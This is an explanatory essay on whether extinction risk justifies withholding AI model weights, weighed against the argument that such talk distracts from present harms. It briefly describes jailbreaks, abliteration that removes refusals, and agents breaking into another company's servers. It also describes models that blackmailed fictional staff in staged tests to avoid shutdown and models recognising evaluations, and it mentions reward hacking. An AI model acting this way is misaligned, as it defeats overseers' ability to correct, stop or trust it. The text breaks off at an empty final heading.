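# Existential risk as a reason to keep AI models closed, and the objection that it distracts from present harms

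## Closed models, existential risk and present harms: the terms of the dispute

Some companies that build large AI models publish them as files that anyone can download, while others keep the files and sell access. Since 2023, some developers and researchers have argued that the most powerful models should not be released, because they could then contribute to human extinction or a disaster on a comparable scale. Critics reply that talk of extinction serves the companies that own the models and draws attention away from harms AI systems already cause, such as false information, discrimination and spam. The two sides often answer different questions, and both use some of the central terms loosely.

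### Weights, and what a developer keeps by keeping them

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that are set during training and make the model work. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or fine-tune it, which means changing it by training it a little further on new examples. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else either sends requests to the developer's machines or has no access. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it.

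An open-weight model is less open than an open-source one. In the sciences and in software, open source has meant that code, data and methods are all public. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, that many AI releases labelled open leave out the training data or part of the code. Outsiders can adapt such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The weights matter most for safety, because a person needs them to repurpose the model.

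Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can control how the model is used. It can run separate programs, called content classifiers, that check what users type and what the model returns, and block what looks dangerous. It can also monitor accounts and close them. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned and reported accounts after finding uses of Claude that could have supported biological weapons development. When somebody finds a new jailbreak (a way of getting a model to drop its refusals), the developer can move every user to a repaired version. It can also withdraw the model altogether. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the leading closed developers often combine classifiers and enforcement of their usage rules with safety training of the model itself.

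Safety training is the only one of these protections that comes with a downloaded file, and a user can undo it. One technique, abliteration, removes a model's tendency to refuse requests, and Hugging Face, the main public library of models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated". Özcan and colleagues warn that users can also weaken the safety training by accident while fine-tuning, and that standard tests often miss the damage. A licence can forbid bad uses, but developers have trouble enforcing it against strangers who already have the file.

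In 2026, Mindgard, a firm that tests AI systems for weaknesses, spent a week getting round the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, until the model produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for nerve agents. Mindgard told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot and heard nothing back. Even an immediate fix by Moonshot would not have changed the copies already on other people's machines.

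Closed models fail in similar ways. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a crowd-sourcing exercise that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The report rates content filters as very effective at reducing misuse but vulnerable to some attacks. A closed developer has a chance to notice an attack and respond to it, though how much this helps depends on how closely the developer is watching.

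### From unreleased to downloadable

Access to AI models ranges from closed to open. At the closed end, only the company's own staff use the model. A less closed option is to give access to chosen partners. The Next Web reported that under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, vetted organisations use the company's cyber models to find and fix security flaws while Anthropic keeps the weights. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview on these terms in 2026. A company can also offer the model, free or paid, to anyone who accepts its conditions, through a chat window or an API that other firms build into their own products. At the open end, the public can download the weights.

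A developer can also move along this range in stages, first limiting access to a few users or releasing smaller versions of the model, while it watches for misuse. OpenAI used this approach, called staged release, for its language model GPT-2 in 2019. A company that offers a model as a service can later make it available for download, but it cannot undo that release.

Many companies offer models with different degrees of openness. OpenAI and Google, for example, publish the weights of some models and sell access to stronger ones. Hugging Face held more than 200,000 open text-generating models in 2025, and among the ten most popular, some were about 400 times the size of others. Few people want all of these closed. The dispute is about the most capable models and who decides which those are. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and is among the most prominent critics of releasing powerful weights,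 called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in Anthropic's position statement of July 2026.

### Existential and catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part of that definition comes from philosophers such as Toby Ord, who includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) prefer to reserve the term for extinction, since that is nearly always what people in the public debate mean. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that need not threaten humanity's survival, such as an engineered disease that kills a million people.

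People on both sides run these terms together. Swoboda and colleagues find examples in an article by Yoshua Bengio, who takes extinction seriously, and in remarks by Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, who thinks the subject gets too much attention. Probability estimates can be vague in the same way. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" (quoted in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Because this doesn't specify an event, it cannot be compared with anyone else's estimate of extinction. The confusion matters when deciding whether to release model weights because the most concrete fears about open models concern cyberattacks and biological weapons. Proof that a model could help with a mass-casualty attack would not prove that it could end humanity, although either might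 be reason enough to keep the model closed.

Two routes lead to such outcomes. Misuse is harm by people who turn a model to bad ends. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues took an AI system built to design medicines and got it to propose thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them possibly deadlier than any known. Loss of control is harm by a system that pursues ends its operators did not intend and cannot stop. The usual argument for it has several steps:

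- People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.
- Nearly any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps its goal intact, so a capable system would tend towards those subgoals whatever its purpose.
- A system that could improve itself might overtake human abilities quickly.
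- Its operators would then notice that it was doing the wrong thing, try to correct it or shut it down, and fail.

A sceptic can reject any of these. The first has already happened in small, harmless cases. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes a game-playing program that its developers rewarded for scoring points in a boat race, and that learned to circle for points without ever finishing.

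Publishing a model's weights affects the risks of misuse and loss of control differently. It gives the model to anyone who wants to misuse it. Loss of control can happen without any release, as when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, but open weights make it harder to remedy because nobody can switch off every copy of a public file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows for models that could enable acute misuse if their weights were open, models that would concentrate too much power if closed, and models that might be dangerous either way.

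The best-known public warning about extinction from AI is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive; Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei; Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott; Bill Gates; and a member of the US Congress, Ted Lieu. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI had published the weights of its image generator the year before, also signed. Meta's leaders did not, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted. The statement doesn't mention weights or release, so a signature shows concern about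 extinction but not a view on whether models should be kept closed.

### Present harms

Confabulation, also called hallucination, is when a model fluently states something false as if it were fact. For example, a student who asks for a book on a subject might get a plausible title attributed to a real author who never wrote it. Brookings gives rates of about 37% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and nearly 60% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI measured these rates on short questions it chose for their difficulty, so they probably overstate how often the models confabulate in ordinary use. Both models are also now old.

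Bias is a systematic tilt in a model's output for or against some group. For example, an employer's screening tool might rank two otherwise identical applications differently because of the names on them. Bias can also depend on language. According to some researchers, a chatbot does harmful things more often when it works in a language that made up little of its training text, and many such languages belong to poorer countries.

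Spammers could use AI to send a small shop owner forty well-written offers from suppliers that do not exist. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI in scams and fraud well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

Spam is a small-scale form of misuse that is already happening, while confabulation and bias are model faults that occur without anyone intending harm. The distinction between present and feared harms is therefore different from the distinction between harms caused by bad users and those caused by bad models. A developer that can ban a bomb-maker's account can use the same tools to ban a spammer's.

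### From the extinction statement to the quarrel over weights

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments, and the statement on extinction risk followed in May. Critics replied within weeks. Timnit Gebru, a researcher and critic of the large AI companies, saw the alarm as a diversion by people who had invested in those companies, and a *Nature* editorial made a similar argument. International summits in 2023 and 2024 focused on safety, but the Paris summit in February 2025 moved away from existential risk.

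Open weights became the main subject of the dispute in July 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration weighed action against such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and many other companies opposed restrictions in a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position three days later. By November, officials had taken no action against Chinese AI companies but were considering a rule requiring US firms to disclose their use of Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. In December, the Business Software Alliance,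 a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights.

### Two claims that people run together

One claim is that existential risk justifies keeping the most capable models closed. It depends on how likely the disaster is and on marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. The other claim, the distraction argument, is that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. It depends on how legislators, funders and newspapers use their time. Whether extinction is a real danger therefore doesn't settle whether talk about it crowds out work on present harms such as fraud.

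Speakers often make several claims at once. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that AI was very unlikely to destroy humanity, and that the idea took the focus away from more important things. The second claim could be true even if the first is false. Gebru's complaint about investors is a separate claim, about motive, and a self-interested warning can still be true.

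A person can accept either claim, both or neither.

| | Talk of existential risk distracts from present harms | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The risk justifies keeping the most capable models closed** | Both claims: no clear example; Brookings comes near on distraction and leaves weights aside | Closure only: Dario Amodei, with qualifications |
| **It does not** | Distraction only: Nick Clegg, when he spoke for Meta | Neither claim: Emad Mostaque; Microsoft |

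These placements are rough because they rest partly on what people did. Amodei signed the 2023 statement and keeps Anthropic's weights closed, arguing that nobody can monitor or withdraw a released model. But he opposes a law that would forbid other developers to publish their weights. He instead wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to determine which are dangerous.

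Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in 2024 that AI's current problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Meta was publishing the weights of its leading models, so it had a commercial interest in downplaying extinction risk, much as critics say closed companies have a commercial interest in emphasizing it.

Mostaque is the clearer example of someone who accepts neither claim, since he warned of extinction while his company gave weights away. Microsoft's technology chief signed the 2023 statement, and the company signed the 2026 letter, whose signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them but still oppose a ban. People at OpenAI and Google also signed the statement, and both companies signed the letter. Both keep their strongest models closed, but a company may do that to protect its revenue without believing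 that the risk requires it.

The remaining combination is coherent, though it has no obvious champion. Someone might want weights held back for fear of engineered disease and also think that speeches about extinction draw resources away from work on bias. The Brookings commentary holds part of this position. It treats existential risk as real but remote, and welcomes the turn in Paris because money and researchers are limited. That ordering relied on a judgement, in July 2025, that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. Seventeen months later AP described frontier models that write their own internal code and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, so the remoteness of existential risk is no longer enough on its own to justify putting present harms first.

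## The case for withholding models because of existential risk

The argument that existential risk justifies keeping the most capable models closed has five premises. Its defenders stress different ones, but assembled it runs like this:

1. A sufficiently capable model could help cause human extinction, or a disaster close to it.
2. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them or monitor what people do with them.
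3. For some threats attack outruns defence, so giving everyone the same model does not cancel the danger.
4. Withholding the weights would prevent the harm, or delay it for long enough to matter.
5. Withholding costs less than the loss it avoids.

If all five hold for a model, its developer should withhold the weights. The argument does not apply to models too weak to do such damage.

### What the premises need

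A model can help cause extinction only if there is a route from the model to the deaths and the model supplies something that people taking that route would otherwise lack. Much of the literature is about lesser harms. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) makes a long, careful case for withholding some model weights, but the case rests on "extreme risks", meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. One yardstick it cites is tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A disaster of that size would be terrible, but it would be far short of extinction.

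To argue that the danger extends to extinction, a defender has to name something worse. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei names mirror life. The molecules of living things have a handedness, as gloves do, and the enzymes that break down biological material work only on molecules of the usual handedness. An organism built from mirror-image molecules might be indigestible to everything on Earth, and in the worst case it could crowd out all other life. A 2024 report by scientists concluded that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than any available when he wrote might shorten that time, though he admits that the risk is obscure and may seem unlikely. This argument depends on a future model helping to create an organism that does not yet exist.

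The evidence for smaller disasters is better. In 2023 Seger and colleagues thought models had arguably not crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks, but advised developers to assume the next generation might. By mid-2025, according to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. That is one company's estimate, and the likelihood may still be small even if tripled.

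The claim that nobody can recall or monitor published weights is the least disputed of the five. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes keeping only the top tier of models closed, notes that strangers can combine a model with others, compress it to run on cheaper machines, build it into an agent with tools, and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge. Repairs don't reliably reach these copies. Seger and colleagues point out that users want ordinary software updates because they usually improve the software, while a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so anyone who wants that ability keeps the old version.

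Withholding a model's weights helps only if closed models are safer than open ones, and the weights can leak. In 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model case by case, and within about a week they had leaked. Publishing one model can also make others less safe. Researchers used two open models to produce strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests, and the same method worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private.

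Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders depends on the threat. With ordinary software it usually favours defenders, because attackers could probably have found a bug anyway, a patch usually fixes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. Seger and colleagues use a set of questions from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe to judge whether the same is true of other technologies. The questions are whether attackers could get the knowledge without publication, how well each side can use it, how many more people would work on defences if it were published, and whether effective fixes exist and how hard they are to spread.

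Developers have trouble finding the source of a fault in an advanced AI model, and their fixes tend to be partial, because they understand little of how these models work inside. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing models would increasingly favour attackers over defenders as the models became more capable. Seger and colleagues also call this conclusion tentative, because the balance between attack and defence varies with the model and its use, and because better defences may be developed.

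Withholding a model prevents harm only if attackers cannot get an equivalent one elsewhere, and the delay is useful only if somebody uses it to prepare. The delay may be short, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. The gap can be much smaller on particular tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 an open model from OpenAI scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that policies focused solely on restriction may reduce governments' visibility without reducing the risk in proportion. Seger and colleagues argue only for a delay, with some models kept closed "at least initially", until safety methods improve and society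 can cope better with misuse.

The case for withholding models must account for what people lose when weights stay private, including the ability to run models on their own machines, adapt them to neglected languages, do research that others can repeat, audit models independently and choose between suppliers. Seger and colleagues think developers could provide much of this by other means, such as privileged access for auditors, staged release, and rewards for people who report dangerous behaviour, though they grant that each substitute has shortcomings.

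Because developers cannot undo a release, withholding a harmless model is also an easier mistake to correct than publishing a dangerous one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. It is a good reason to wait when in doubt, at least when waiting sacrifices only convenience or income, but a weaker one when waiting means losing power, since a company or government that gained a decisive lead while everyone else waited might never give it up. How to weigh such losses against an unlikely but enormous one is a further question, about expected value.

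### From sharing research to publishing weights

The argument began in December 2015, when Sam Altman and Elon Musk announced OpenAI and promised to make its work available to everyone. When an interviewer asked whether this would empower a villain, Altman answered that many AIs in many hands would probably keep the occasional bad actor in check. Scott Alexander, who then wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, objected within days in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015).

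Alexander worried more about careless people than malicious ones, and he argued that openness would let the most careless person determine how quickly AI is developed. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Careful work is slower, so Dr. Good can win only if he has a head start, for example because the best researchers have joined him. If he publishes the basic principles while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral downloads them and switches the system on, and it is then too late to correct any mistakes.

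This reasoning depends on two conditions that Alexander stated. The first is a hard takeoff, a sudden jump from an AI of roughly animal ability to one far beyond humans. He thought this plausible partly because evolution took millions of years to produce hominids with spears, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands more. The second is that control is difficult, so that a system with a faulty goal would resist correction. He accepted that if progress were slow and control easy, openness would do some good by preventing anyone from using sole possession of AI to gain too much power. But he thought a monopoly would be far less bad than extinction.

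The essay soon reached OpenAI's founders. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, sent it to Musk and warned him that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem. Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, answered the same day. He wrote that if there were a hard takeoff, and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. It would therefore "make sense to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit, and that the company did not have to share the science, although sharing was right for the time being because it helped recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

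In March 2024, after Musk had sued the company, OpenAI published the passage about becoming less open, to show that he had understood the plan (OpenAI, 2024). *Steve Jobs and hiring* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the exchange with Hassabis from court documents.

Some researchers who took the danger seriously disagreed with Alexander. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the first human-level AI would require large-scale computing, and he wanted public opinion to turn against large secret projects. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement within and outside the AI safety community, and noted that many people feared concentrating the power to build such a system in a few hands.

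Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) covers considerations on both sides. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked how sharing source code and scientific ideas would affect the problems of getting advanced AI to do what its designers intend and getting the people who control it to use it for the common good. His most serious objection to openness was that it would make the race to develop advanced AI closer. Suppose a leading team has a working system and needs six more months to make it safe. If several rivals are close behind, the team can take those months only by giving up its lead to someone less careful. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. With more competitors, it is more likely that at least one will go ahead regardless.

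Bostrom also doubted Altman's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. If developers share their designs, the AIs may share the same flaw. He also observed that having many competing humans did little to protect the other hominid species.

On the other side, he thought outsiders might improve safety work more than they improved capabilities. Developers get objective feedback on whether a system works, but they can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe, and outsiders are less prone to the same illusions. Openness would also make a small group less likely to capture the benefits, and teams that expected to share those benefits even if they lost the race would have less reason to rush. He judged that openness would increase existential risk by making the race closer and reduce it by involving more outsiders, and he favoured openness about safety methods and goals almost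 without reservation. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now might decide differently, since openness could bring the benefits of AI sooner and almost 1% of the population dies each year.

He also considered a general version of Sutskever's plan, in which a developer is open early, when little is at stake, and closes later. This would capture the early benefits at little risk. But a developer that can reverse its openness gives no guarantee that it will share advanced AI, and such a guarantee was one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

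All three men were thinking mostly of code and ideas, while the current debate is about weights. Alexander explains why the difference matters in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. He recalls assuming in 2015 that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could run a frontier lab. Computing power turned out to matter far more than he had expected, so people who download a model can use and adapt it but cannot build its stronger successor. He now calls himself neutral on open weights, though he doubts that they can last.

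The economics that weakened the earlier fear strengthened the fear of malicious users. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model cost Meta between $1.7 million and $3.4 million in computing, while running it on a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents. Almost anyone can therefore afford to ask a finished model a dangerous question, even though few people can afford to build a leading one. By 2023 the argument for withholding models was mainly about malicious users and less about Dr. Amoral.

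### Amodei's position in July 2026

Amodei's post of 27 July 2026 for Anthropic makes a narrower argument than many accounts of it suggest. Of the two "nightmare scenarios" he describes, the one that worries him more is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, builds more powerful models than the United States has and uses them for permanent military superiority or deep repression at home. Open weights are irrelevant to this scenario, because the most dangerous model, he writes, may be one that its makers train in secret and give only to the army and the security ministry.

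Open weights matter only to his second worry, that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will be seriously misaligned, pursuing goals their makers did not intend. He thinks open models are "potentially" more dangerous here because their developers lose control of them.

He relies on biology to support the claim that attack outruns defence. A capable enough model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials. Defence takes years even in the best case, for which his example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. In his January essay, he explains that a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for enormous numbers of people. He was more hopeful there about cyberattacks, where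 defenders who invest enough might keep up. So he rejects the industry letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, and wants models tested before release to settle the question.

Amodei opposes a general ban and does not ask for closure as such. He argues that stopping American firms from using Chinese open models would do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants to end sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also wants mandatory tests of both open and closed models for cyber, biological and alignment risks, which he says would have to be global and include China to work. Axios reported that critics, including the White House adviser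 David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business.

The tests could still keep some models closed in practice. Testing before release has little point unless some result would stop or change the release, and a model safe enough behind a developer's filters might not be safe enough as a download. Alexander found the position ambiguous because Amodei praises open models that lack dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year. Other proposals are more explicit. MAIAM would keep every top-tier model closed, and Özcan and colleagues would restrict access where there are credible threats of misuse.

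### Misuse and loss of control, taken separately

People can use a closed model only through its developer, who can try to block those seeking help with an attack. Amodei thinks this matters because few people have both the wish to kill on a vast scale and the ability to do it. Someone able to make and release a plague usually has long training and a career to lose. A model that could guide an untrained person through weeks or months of laboratory work and correct their mistakes would give that ability to people who already want to kill on that scale.

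Amodei also raises an objection he says he has rarely heard from sceptics. Disturbed people may lack the patience for months of work, and may not be drawn to a disease that could infect them and cannot be aimed at chosen victims. He thinks this is weak protection, because the motive has to appear only once and terrorist groups have shown that they can be patient.

Alexander accepts that misuse is the more troubling danger from open models but would wait before acting on it. Most bioterrorists fail, and the median death toll among the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he expects a small attack first and a government ban soon after. He acknowledges the main weakness of this plan, which is that attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no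 small attack in between. A second weakness is that a ban after the first attack would stop new releases but could not recall the models that the attacker and others had already downloaded.

Misuse is therefore a direct reason to keep a model closed if the model adds to what attackers could do and no equally capable model is freely available. Its link to extinction is less direct, because only the speculative cases, such as mirror life, threaten everyone.

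Loss of control, in which a system overpowers its operators and keeps going, could by contrast threaten humanity as a whole, but keeping the system's weights private might not prevent it, as the break-in at Hugging Face suggests. Amodei reports a laboratory experiment in which Claude, on learning that it was about to be shut down, sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and models from other leading companies often did the same. The tests were staged, and he thinks the danger is far from certain, but they show that such misbehaviour can arise while the developer holds all the weights.

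His remedies for this danger are better training, research into what happens inside models, monitoring of models in use, and laws that make companies disclose what they find. Of these, only monitoring depends much on keeping the weights private. His proposed tests may also work less well here than for biological risk, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified some of its alignment evaluations as tests, and a misaligned model might behave well until testing ended.

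Open weights would still make loss of control worse, because nobody could switch off all the copies and more people would run the system, some of them carelessly. But Alexander points out that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. If companies had already made their own systems safe, they could use those months, and their stronger AI, to prepare for a dangerous open model. If they had not, the danger would have existed inside the companies half a year earlier.

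Amodei casts doubt on the reassuring half of that reply by arguing that well-behaved AIs may not be able to protect people from a badly behaved one that uses a technology in which attack has the advantage. Keeping models closed could also leave safety faults undetected if Bostrom was right that outsiders see faults that developers miss, though a company can let chosen researchers examine a model without publishing it. Closed models don't end the race Bostrom feared either, since closed companies compete with one another and face the same pressure to skip the last six months of safety work.

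Alexander thinks the danger of an AI takeover justifies acting before there is any visible harm, because a system smarter than people would hide its intentions until it was ready. He does not aim that effort at open models, because the strongest systems appear first in companies that keep their weights private, and a takeover would most likely begin there.

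## The case that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The distraction argument took its public form within three days of the pause letter, which the Future of Life Institute published on 28 March 2023. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues. The four did not welcome the citation, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR (2023), which Gebru founded, published their reply on 31 March.

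They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" had overshadowed these by turning the discussion to imagined machine minds. The letter left out three harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media were spreading prejudice and damaging the supply of information, and power was becoming concentrated among a few.

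They also worried that people who picture a mind behind the text trust it too readily and hold the machine responsible for what its builders did. The four wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for what their products generate. They wanted people already affected by AI to have a say too, including immigrants who face automated border controls and workers who developed post-traumatic stress while filtering chatbot output. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

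The statement on extinction, two months later, drew the same response from a wider circle. In June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda and colleagues find two complaints in it. Doomsday talk encourages nations to race one another, which brings AI companies investment and weakens demands for regulation. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. (Huw Price and Matthew Connelly objected in July, in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), that people can worry about two things at once.)

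These critics disagree about how real the danger of extinction is. Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender call it imaginary in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in early 2024. They compare chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give stock answers to any question. The comparison fits poorly now that models write much of their developers' code and have broken into other companies' servers. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark in 2023 that the risk was low but that most signatories sincerely feared it. In a tweet reproduced in Techdirt's *It’s Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking About What Could Go*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called the long-term concerns valid but complained that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" them to divert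 attention. So a critic can make the distraction argument while granting that extinction is possible and that the people warning of it are sincere.

### What the talk might crowd out

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the version of this argument that is hardest to dismiss. They think extinction by a rogue AI is possible but extremely unlikely, and they support some research on it. They object only to making it a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, whose own AI chief had signed the statement calling for that priority.

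Their main premise is that people and institutions have limited time, money and attention. Calo relies on it too. He grants that in theory society could deal with immediate and distant dangers together, but says that in practice attention to one takes attention from the other. He points out that the statement itself uses the word "priority", which implies that something else will rank lower.

Critics describe several ways talk of extinction could distract from present harms, and one is by making those harms look small to the public. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) ask, "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" They fear that confabulation and threats to privacy come to seem trivial by comparison. Richards and colleagues add that people take cues from one another about what deserves notice, so a vivid fear can dominate public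 discussion.

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a subtler kind of displacement in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They accept that the pause letter raises real subjects but say it gives the wrong version of each. Its signatories worry about floods of deliberate propaganda, while people are already being harmed by relying on careless machine-written text. The news site CNET used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. On this account, someone could read a great deal about AI and false information without learning about confabulation. The signatories also ask whether machines should take every job, while the workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT earned less than two dollars an hour.

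Talk of extinction might also use up legislators' time. Richards and colleagues observe that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, and a law designed for a future superintelligence may suit today's problems poorly. Hanna and Bender think this was already happening in the summer of 2023, when AI companies met President Biden and made voluntary commitments on "the most significant sources of AI risks". They consider the commitments toothless. They also accuse corporate laboratories of using research reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their examples of unreliable research are a Microsoft preprint that claimed to find signs of general intelligence in GPT-4, and OpenAI's reports on the model, whose claims outsiders cannot test because the company keeps the training data secret.

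Calo predicted that a campaign against extinction would require little of companies beyond vague white papers, workshops led by speculative philosophers, and donations to sympathetic computer science departments. These would be cheap compared with repairing bias or paying for environmental damage. His prediction looks weaker now, because the mandatory tests that Amodei proposed in 2026 could stop a company from releasing a product. That would cost far more than a workshop, although no such law exists and proposing one costs nothing.

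Concern about extinction could also draw research money and talent away from present harms. Jecker and colleagues say that investors support philosophers who study AI's future threats, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that "sci-fi worries" have "diverted resources from real, pressing AI risks", including security flaws. None of them gives figures for this. Richards and colleagues note, however, that some research serves both purposes. Work on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems, for example, would help against present-day deception as well as against a rogue machine. They worry more about researchers' time, and give the example of a rule that made scientists fill in questionnaires about existential risk when they might be checking whether their models amplify social biases.

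The last issue is who gets to advise. If the danger is a future superintelligence, the obvious experts are the people building the most advanced systems, but if it is a benefits system that wrongly refuses claimants, the claimants know something the engineers don't. In its reply, DAIR asks for such people to join the conversation and says that neither "unelected tech leaders" nor academics who depend on Silicon Valley money should settle it. *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a University of Washington press release about a longer article by Jecker and colleagues, accuses industry leaders of "monopolizing global discourse".

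Richards and colleagues note that leading researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies bias and similar harms, signed neither of the 2023 warnings, and they take this as a sign of the same problem. This is weak evidence of exclusion, since Gebru and Bender chose not to sign the pause letter because they disagreed with it. An invitation list for a government summit would be better evidence.

Richards and colleagues also claim that the competition runs in only one direction, and the argument depends on this. Putting existential risk first may hinder work on known harms, they say, but "the converse is not true". They reason that extinction could come only after many visible steps, such as full automation of mining and chip-making, and that work on present problems helps to guard those steps. Teaching people to resist online fraud, for example, would make it harder for any future machine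 to manipulate them. This does not hold for every danger. An attacker who wanted help with a virus would not need an automated economy, and measures against bias or spam do nothing to stop him. If attention is as limited as they say, present harms should also be able to crowd out rare disasters, and *Nature* more or less called for that in its headline.

### Fear as advertising

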